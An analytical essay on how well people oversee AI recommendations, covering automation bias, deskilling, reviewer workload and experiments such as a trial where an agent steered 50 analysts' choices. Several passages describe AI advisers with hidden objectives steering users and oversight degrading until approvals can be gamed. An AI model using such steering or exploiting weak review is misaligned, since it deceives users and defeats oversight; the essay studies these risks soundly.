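The −0.90 is the most striking number in the meta-analysis, but it appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1. Both came from a research group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. "Failure" in this measure also means that the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots faced a different situation, in which the system kept running but recommended the wrong thing. So the case for a boundary between analysis and recommendation depends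 at least as much on the individual experiments as on the pooled figure.

Most of the participants were students, so experts doing their own jobs may react differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the predicted harm after failures did not appear.

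Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the failures in this experiment were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close, while the support software kept working, so one would expect good software to help. They also object that the situation awareness test covered which readings were important, when operators need to know their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings suggested that automation left them more out of the loop. These are good objections, but they don't supply the missing evidence from professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings and call the question open.

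Other experiments complicate the idea that each further step of automation reduces the operator's situation awareness. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, split a fast-changing control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. When the machine selected the option, their 30 participants had a lower workload, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but higher situation awareness, which contradicts it. Performance was only slightly better. People and machines that generated options together did significantly worse than either did alone, so asking the operator to add her own ideas to the software's list won't necessarily improve it.

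Requiring a person's approval still seems to have some benefit over letting the system act alone. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) describes a simulated submarine task in which participants classified other vessels with no aid, with recommendations or with software that classified them automatically. When the software made mistakes late in the task, participants who received recommendations were more likely to notice than those whose software acted by itself. But the participants who received recommendations did worse than the unaided group on the tasks the software didn't cover.

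*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of software in simulated air traffic control. One highlighted aircraft on converging paths, and the other moved one of the aircraft to a new altitude by itself. Both missed the same six of 30 conflicts. The 102 students with highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster than the 102 whose software normally resolved conflicts for them. Neither version recommended an action, so the experiment supports the general pattern but doesn't show at what degree of automation the trouble starts.

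### What the software settles before anyone chooses

A recommendation affects the choice first through the options it includes. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied software that compared twelve treatment plans for sepsis. Each plan combined a decision about fluids with a decision about vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The software could not recommend a change of antibiotic, even for a patient who needed one.

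The next influence is the criterion for comparing the options. The sepsis software ranked its plans by the patient's estimated risk of dying in hospital. That criterion is sensible, but it leaves out disability after the patient goes home. The weights in the earlier power-grid example had the same kind of effect, since changing the weight on safety was enough to reverse the top two plans.

The order of the list can affect which options the operator looks at first. This hardly matters with three options but matters a great deal with the 300 in the Air Force's experiments. A default has more influence because it determines what happens if the operator does nothing. If a plan takes effect unless the operator objects within ten minutes, a distracted operator can accept it without reviewing it.

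Sivaraman and colleagues measured how strongly physicians' choices moved towards the treatments the software named. They randomly assigned 228 critical-care physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid for complex cases. Each physician also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

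| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians chose the software's top treatment in 8.0% of cases without advice and in 26.8% when the software recommended it. When the software instead listed options to consider, the share who chose a listed treatment rose from 15.6% to 38.5%. The effect was not measurably weaker when the advice was poor. Warnings also changed decisions: when the software wrongly advised against good treatments, physicians' use of them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

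Yet the physicians given a single recommendation made the best decisions, and did far better than if they had always followed it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, with a little more fluid or a different level of vasopressor. A few wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the patient, and one said it felt like having someone watch over the decision. Their advantage over the group shown options to avoid was statistically significant, but none of the three groups given advice differed significantly from physicians without it.

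This is good evidence against the idea that a more prescriptive system always leads to worse decisions. It doesn't contradict Sarter and Schroeder, though, because all three kinds of advice were about what to do, and no group received analysis alone.

A single recommendation may work less well where people legitimately want different things. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) cites earlier work showing that recommending only one option can introduce substantial bias when users' preferences differ. Physicians treating sepsis mostly share the aim of keeping the patient alive, but grid operators, factory owners and households may disagree about how much interruption is acceptable, and one plan cannot represent all their preferences.

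### Who has real authority?

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Whoever has the information tends to have real authority. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are similar, she will usually do better to approve his proposal than to guess at an alternative.

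Their model shows why she might rationally stop checking. Her expected payoff is:

U = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

B is the value of the best project to the superior. E is the probability that she learns the facts for herself, and g(E) is the time and effort this takes her. The subordinate is informed with probability *e*. If only he is informed, she approves his favourite project, which gives her on average a fraction α of B. The closer α is to 1, the more closely their interests match.

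Investigating a little more is worthwhile for a superior as long as the gain, (1 − αe)B, outweighs the extra effort. The gain shrinks as her subordinate becomes better informed or his aims move closer to hers, so she has less reason to check his advice.

To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose B is 100 and the cost of investigating is 50E². Her best choice of E is then 1 − αe.

| | Mediocre adviser | Good adviser |
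|---|---|---|
| Adviser is informed (*e*) | 50% | 90% |
| Match of interests (α) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Superior learns the facts herself (E) | 70% | 19% |
| Adviser's proposal passes without an informed check | 15% | 73% |
| Superior's expected payoff | 55 | 83 |

She is much better off with the good adviser, although he now controls most of the decisions. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that she and her adviser prefer the same project. Proposals she would have rejected then get through in 6% of decisions with the mediocre adviser (40% of 15%) and about 7% with the good one (10% of 73%). The good adviser makes fewer such proposals, but she catches a smaller share of them.

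Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior loses real authority when she has too many subordinates to supervise or too little time. Both conditions are common in operational settings. The subordinate chooses which of the facts he has learned to report, so even a careful superior may have only those facts to work with.

The model fits software reasonably well. A planning system that favours targets because they are easy to confirm has the same effect as a subordinate with different aims, even though it has no personal ambitions. The model fits worst where it assumes that the superior knows how good her adviser is and how far their interests agree. Someone using a new AI system has to estimate both, often from a short trial.

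A doctor who must approve every treatment plan has formal authority. But if the software holds the only usable summary of the patient's record and she has two minutes to decide, she has lost most of her real authority.

### Initiative and interpretation

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents built on language models take this further. She is mainly concerned with data fusion, an early step in the kill chain, which is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

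With older tools, people decided in advance what the software should flag, trust or discard. A language-model agent can take over more of the work. It can take the initiative, for example by redirecting a sensor, looking for more evidence or deciding when to ask a person for help. It can also interpret ambiguous data and instructions. Even if a developer requires the agent to consult a person when it is uncertain, the language model may have to judge whether that rule applies.

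In one example, a commander says that a hostage is probably on one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. The agent searches the available feeds, finds that three cameras have picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, and reports a likely truck. In doing so, it has chosen which evidence counts. It may also use its memory of earlier events, so two situations that look identical to an officer can lead to different recommendations. The officer then can't easily tell whether the agent had information she lacked or made a mistake.

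Davidovic starts from the minimum standard that human judgement must be part of the explanation of why an outcome occurred. The main reasons a particular target was struck are the commander's intention and the data that identified the target. She argues that if an agent breaks that intention into sub-goals and also selects and interprets the data, a human's final approval explains very little. She concludes that such agents cannot meet the requirement for human judgement when they fuse data or manage a battle in which people may be killed.

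Davidovic compares a person who approves a strike based on an agent's selection to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out a video that supported the alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

This is a philosophical argument about systems that may not yet be in use. Davidovic says it is unclear how much progress militaries have made with them, and that there is no public evidence that her main example, Anduril's Lattice platform, relies on a language-model agent. Annett and Giordano write that early AI deployments in intelligence and reconnaissance have already narrowed the options people perceive before they begin their review, but they give no data to support this.

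### Haven't staffs always done this?

An obvious reply is that commanders have never seen raw information. Intelligence officers decide which reports matter, planners discard most of their ideas, and a general chooses among the few plans that remain. Aghion and Tirole's examples all involve humans too. Company boards approve what executives put before them, and a president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Davidovic's analogy also uses a human, a police officer. If filtering by others were enough to make a decision meaningless, very few decisions by senior people would be meaningful.

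The reply is right about filtering, but it doesn't refute Davidovic's standard. When a staff officer discards a plan, her judgement helps explain what follows. Her superiors can question her, and a court can hold her responsible. If a language model discards the plan, the explanation lies in general choices made by developers and commanders who never considered that plan.

Organisations can also bring a subordinate's aims closer to their own. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment, training, career prospects and rules that limit what subordinates may do. Training and rules have rough equivalents for software, but career prospects do not. Questioning a language model is also less useful than questioning a subordinate, because the model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Language models can also change their answers from one run to the next, as they did in the nuclear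 benchmark, so asking again may produce a different plan instead of a defence of the first one.

Software has some advantages over a human staff. It can keep every candidate plan with its score and the data behind it, whereas planners rarely record every idea they reject. People also rationalise, hide mistakes and tell their superiors what they want to hear. Davidovic herself proposes that parts of an agent's control software should not depend on a language model's interpretation, which would give some of the initiative back to the people who write the rules.

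The strength of her argument therefore depends on whether the person can get facts the agent did not select. An officer with minutes to approve a strike may have no source besides the agent. A grid operator planning for tomorrow can open the loading table, check each line under each plan and call the power station.

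## Do people judge the recommendations independently?

People often don't judge recommendations independently, even when they could. A grid operator who can open the loading table must still choose to do so, and experiments suggest that people with good access to the facts let an AI system make much of the decision for them. They also reject good advice, sometimes out of habit. Researchers have documented both failures well, mostly in short experiments. The evidence that long use of such systems erodes people's skills is weaker.

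### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The most direct test is *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment, worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with a subsidised advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. Its board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by 3–4% and otherwise to close it, but hadn't said how to measure productivity.

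Each analyst had to make four choices to reach an estimate, each between two defensible options. Any one of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to put it on the other side of the board's threshold.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
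| Weight of each farm | All farms count equally | Bigger producers count more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those that joined | The whole membership | 81% |

For each analyst, a virtual coin flip determined which side the agent would take on each of these choices and on the final recommendation. The agent was instructed to make the strongest honest case for its side. It was not allowed to falsify data, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position. The analysts did not know about these instructions.

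When an expert and an agent agree, researchers studying ordinary work can't tell whether the agent persuaded the expert or both reached the same conclusion separately. The coin flip solves this problem because an uninfluenced expert would agree with a randomly chosen preference only half the time. Across the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent 86% of the time.

Some analysts in the trial had an agent that favoured yield per hectare, and the rest had one that favoured yield per unit of cost. The main estimate is a gap of 72 percentage points between the shares of the two groups choosing a given option, averaged over the four choices. For example, if 86% of each group followed the agent, 86% of the first group and 14% of the second would choose yield per hectare, a gap of 72 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 83 points, so even the low end is a very large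 effect.

The two numbers also fit together in another way. Out of 100 choices, about 72 would have gone whichever way the agent leaned. In the other 28, the analyst would have picked the same option regardless, and the coin would have landed on that option about half the time. Adding those 14 to the 72 gives 86. (This assumes that nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it.)

Many analysts probably had not formed an opinion before the agent gave its own. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal in a discussion pulls later judgements towards it.

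But the agent also swayed analysts who had already made up their minds. In the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference before the agent did, analysts switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% of the time if it agreed, an estimated effect of 53 percentage points. The sample is small, but these cases are the most telling in the trial because the analysts already had a view of their own. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code and then argued against two of the plan's choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation", according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

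The effect on the final recommendation was weaker and less certain. When the agent leaned towards expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it leaned towards closure. The estimated effect was 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's lean made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 7% of such trials, above the usual 5% limit. The result therefore doesn't establish that the agent's lean affected recommendations, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and even less certain (p = 0.110).

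The agent may have had little left to influence by then, because it had already shaped the analysts' estimates, and an estimate and the board's threshold together largely determined the recommendation. The researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or close from the agent's four earlier leans alone, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, not one of the tests they had registered, so it deserves less weight than the 72 points.

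### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained each choice without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as the others, with average scores of 71 and 73 out of 100.

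The trial's questionnaire asked analysts why they chose a method. An analyst who found the agent's reasons convincing would naturally give them, and leaving out where she first heard them doesn't prove that she had forgotten. Several news reports said the analysts didn't notice the agent's influence, but the questionnaire answers don't establish that. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or simply went along.

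Other research does make self-deception plausible. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents' valuations moved towards those prices as much as the students' did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

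A written explanation of a decision doesn't reliably show who made it. A supervisor who reads a well-argued justification for a switching plan or a drug dose can't infer that the person who signed it weighed the alternatives. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about people's own reports of how much they relied on AI.

### Deferral without error

None of the choices in this trial was wrong in the ordinary sense. An analyst who is persuaded by a good argument to measure yield per hectare has behaved reasonably, and a human colleague might have persuaded her in the same way. A reviewer checking for mistakes couldn't have found the agent's influence, because the code and arithmetic could be correct under either option.

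The experts' deferral to the agent still matters here because their signatures are supposed to add independent judgement. The trial assigned the agent's side at random, but when the researchers ran it without an assigned side, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. Outside the trial, many analysts who use the same model would therefore be pushed towards the same options.

Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four choices, so that two of them would agree on all four about 6% of the time. If both followed the same agent's preference 86% of the time, they would agree on any one choice 76% of the time and on all four 33% of the time. A board that commissioned two reports could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

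The trial has several limitations. The task was fictional and the data synthetic, so the result affected no real farmers. The trial used only one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic was studying its own product. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. The agent was instructed to argue for one side, so an agent that presented both sides might have had much less influence. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against adjusting the plan to fit the data.

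The trial also didn't randomly assign any analysts to work without AI, so it can compare agents that lean in opposite directions but can't show whether analysts would do better without one. Eleven analysts chose to work without AI. Six of their analyses had serious flaws, compared with three of the 50 done with the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65. These eleven may have differed from the rest in skill or motivation, so the comparison is only weak evidence that deference had large benefits.

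IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though with only 50 participants the trial could have missed a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found more resistance among experts. Its 20 participants, all professionals, used the same agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, but finished less of the test.

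### When the advice is wrong

Most research on automation bias uses questions with a correct answer, so that deferring to bad advice shows up as a mistake. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They could check each diagnosis against the system's readings. The researchers recorded which readings participants opened, to see how people came to accept a false diagnosis.

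People accepted the aid's wrong diagnoses in three ways. Some didn't check all the readings they needed. Others saw that the readings contradicted the aid but discounted them. The rest opened the right readings but didn't take in what they showed, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of mouse clicks would reveal only the first of these. Incomplete checking and false acceptance occurred with all three versions of the aid, from one that only diagnosed faults to one that largely handled them itself. An aid's failures changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

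Doctors make similar mistakes with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The errors lowered the doctors' scores despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

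Bad analysis can mislead people too. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images with a language model's estimate of the cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in half the assessments. They chose the right next step for the patient 84.0% of the time when the estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Most of the decline came from trainees in their early years. The model supplied only an estimate and the trainees chose the next step, so limiting a system to analysis doesn't remove the risk that people will defer to it.

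Experienced specialists do better but are still vulnerable. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

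| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. These rates don't apply directly to a hospital, where a good tool would make far fewer errors and the radiologist would know that a patient's health was at stake.

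All three medical experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. To separate the two, researchers need a baseline of how well people do without advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved decisions and wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to verify.

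Users' ratings give little warning that an AI adviser is steering them towards worse choices. Sabour, Liu and colleagues published an experiment in September 2026 in which some AI advisers had a hidden objective to steer people towards a worse product or a worse way of handling a personal problem. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, among the 233 participants, these advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option five- to eightfold. Yet between 76% and 87% of the people who used them called them helpful. The decisions were everyday ones, such as which fitness tracker to buy, but the result is a reason for caution about any operational tool when the main evidence for it is that its users trust it.

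### Evidence from military tasks

Military experiments show the same tendency, although few of the published ones involve soldiers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested whether people who know more about AI defer to it less. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice that participants believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst.

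In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. If the pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make officers more deferential to AI than no course at all. This is an inference, because the participants were members of the public and the experiment compared people with different backgrounds without training anyone.

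*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested higher-stakes decisions. Participants briefly saw images of people, classified them as enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire in a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, which substantially reduced their accuracy because the advice was random. The images were hard to judge, and participants could not look at them again. An officer with other sources might keep the original decision more often, but one whose only source is the agent is in much the same position as these participants.

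### When people reject good advice

Deference is harder to correct because people also dismiss warnings they should heed. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts they got from prescribing software. If an alert is irrelevant nine times out of ten, people learn to click it away, and they then miss it the one time it is relevant.

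Overriding a recommendation can be the right decision. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) reports that doctors overrode about 53% of alerts, and that reviewers judged roughly half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. So neither the override rate nor the acceptance rate alone can show how well doctors were judging the advice.

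Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 90 of them are right. A perfect reviewer accepts those 90 and rejects the other 10. A careless reviewer who accepts 90 at random has the same 90% acceptance rate, but will on average accept 9 of the 10 wrong recommendations and reject 9 of the right ones.

People can also turn against software for mistakes they would forgive in a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to rely on it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), by contrast, found that members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible if people start with high expectations and lose faith after seeing an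 error. Logg and colleagues also tested American national-security professionals, who relied less on algorithmic advice than the public did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

Air traffic controllers sometimes reject a machine's advice even when it matches their own earlier solution. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) recorded how 16 experienced controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. The researchers later disguised the same traffic situations and showed each controller either their own earlier solution or a colleague's different one, presented as a machine's advice. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, but still rejected roughly a quarter of them.

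The controllers may have distrusted the machine. Or, because controllers don't always solve the same problem the same way, they might have rejected a quarter of their old solutions whoever had proposed them. The experiment didn't measure their reasons. It does show that acceptance depends partly on whether a plan resembles what the person would have done, which is a weak test of whether the plan is safe.

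Doctors perform measurably worse when they underuse a model's help. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Some of that advantage may come from the researchers' prompts, since the doctors had to write their own, but the doctors still left much of the available help unused.

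Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists who received AI predictions gave them too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves. If a radiologist and an algorithm both study the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate tests, because an artefact in the image could mislead both. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is better to send cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

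That conclusion doesn't hold everywhere. The critical-care physicians in the sepsis experiment made much better decisions than they would have by always following the software. In cyber defence, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts reported emails and explains its verdicts. Analysts who used it improved the accuracy of their verdicts by 77% relative to a control group. Bono works for Microsoft, and a trial of a good agent can't show what analysts would do with a compromised one.

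Observations from routine care are also less alarming than the experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot assessed real patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers compared notes by specialists who had the chatbot's report with notes by colleagues who did not, and a classification program could barely tell the two sets apart. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but notes are an indirect measure, because they would not show deference if the chatbot mostly reached the conclusions the doctors would have reached anyway.

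### What long use does to skill

The experiments described so far tested people whose skills were intact. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation gradually erodes those skills. Designers leave people the tasks they can't automate, including taking over when something unusual goes wrong. An operator who rarely controls the plant by hand gets out of practice and loses the situation awareness she needs to step in, so she is poorly prepared for the hardest part of her job.

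Bainbridge saw a second irony in asking people to check a computer's decisions when the computer makes them because it can weigh more factors than people can, or weigh them faster. If nobody can follow the calculation in time, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This applies closely to a system that ranks hundreds of switching plans. Bainbridge reasoned from industrial control rooms and the psychology of skill, and didn't measure how fast the decline happens.

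Later studies give her partial support. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without the navigation display and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. This suggests that attention during automated flight and hours of manual practice both matter, though the study was too small to settle it.

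*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. Loss of skill is a plausible cause of this drop. But the study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may also have contributed.

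Failing to acquire a skill is a different problem from losing one. *Schwächt KI die Coding-Skills?* (Dobler, 2026) reports on an Anthropic study in which developers who had AI help understood their code 17% worse than those who wrote it unaided. This finding is more relevant to a newly trained operator, who may never have planned a substation's switching by hand, than to a veteran.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to do her own task while assessing each step the agent proposes, anticipating its side effects and keeping track of a long plan. The agent also produces text faster than she can read it. She begins to approve requests out of habit and to judge quality by quick signs, such as fluent writing or code that passes its tests. Because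 she evaluates less evidence herself, she gets less practice at the thinking that oversight requires, which makes her next review worse.

They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so if tired users approve poor work, their approvals could train later models to produce more of it. Users would then have to oversee models that are better at getting approval but no easier to check.

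Each step in this argument has some support, but the argument as a whole is an inference. Much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to write essays, learn or program, and some is developers' own accounts of boredom and detachment. One cited study found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that a controller would miss a dangerous plan. It is also hard to separate the effect of overseeing an agent from the effect of no longer doing the work oneself. To test the full claim, researchers would have to follow the same operators for months or years, plant occasional errors in the system's recommendations, and compare the operators' detection rates with those of colleagues who kept working by hand.

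## How much can a reviewer check in the time available?

Even a skilled and sceptical operator needs time to check a recommendation, and the tools in the US Air Force's experiments could draft ten plans in less time than it takes to read one. The number of recommendations that get a proper review depends on how many people are available and how long each check takes. But extra time doesn't help with every error. A reviewer can study a recommendation for an hour and still approve it if the data behind it is wrong. Something like this appears to have happened before a US missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026.

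### When the work exceeds the staff

Suppose a system makes *r* recommendations an hour, each takes *t* minutes to check, and *n* people share the work. They have 60n minutes between them every hour, so their load is:

load = r × t / (60 × n)

Below 1, the reviewers can keep up on average. Above 1, either a queue grows or the checks get shorter.

For example, 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours at 8 minutes each need 8,000 minutes of review. Five people working all 24 hours have 7,200 minutes, so their load is 1.11. By the end of the day, either 100 recommendations are still waiting or the average check has shrunk to 7.2 minutes. If each person works a normal eight-hour shift, they have only 2,400 minutes in total, or 2.4 minutes per recommendation. All the inputs in this example and the ones that follow are illustrative.

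Queues also form below a load of 1, because recommendations tend to arrive in bursts. A standard formula covers a single reviewer when arrivals are random and some checks take much longer than others:

average wait = t × load / (1 − load)

If each check takes 8 minutes, the average wait is 8 minutes when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time, 32 minutes at 80% and about two and a half hours at 95%. A plan to relieve a power line this afternoon could be useless after that long a wait, so a workload that a manager might consider efficient gives the reviewer a strong incentive to check faster.

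The cost of checking faster shows up in the number of flawed recommendations that people approve. If *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* the share that are flawed and *d* the share of flaws that reviewers catch, the expected number is:

flawed approvals = N × e × (1 − d)

With 1,000 recommendations, 3% of them flawed and reviewers catching half the flaws, 15 flawed recommendations pass. (The formula leaves out the sound recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject.)

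The catch rate will probably fall below half if the volume rises, since each check gets less time. Suppose that every eight minutes of checking halves the number of undetected flaws, and that five people are always on duty and divide their time equally.

| Recommendations in 24 hours | Minutes for each | Share of flaws caught | Flawed approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14.4 | 71% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 46% | 16 |
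| 2,000 | 3.6 | 27% | 44 |
| 4,000 | 1.8 | 14% | 103 |

Going from 1,000 recommendations to 2,000 almost triples the flawed approvals, because there are twice as many flaws and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Real catch rates won't follow such a smooth curve, but they should still fall as volume grows wherever checking takes effort.

Reviewers could spend seconds on trivial recommendations and save their time for dangerous ones. This works if they can tell them apart before reading them. Often the software that makes the recommendations also sorts them, so reviewers would give the least attention to a dangerous plan that it had labelled routine.

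### Approval fatigue

The arithmetic does not account for approval fatigue, which is people's tendency to give each request less thought when they face a long run of them.

Medicine has some of the best data on how people respond to repeated prompts. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians, whose software issued drug warnings and reminders about recommended care. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient.

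The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. The number of prompts shown at once and the number of repeats seem to matter more than how busy the day is. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders are often sicker, so some clinicians may have been right to deal with something else first.

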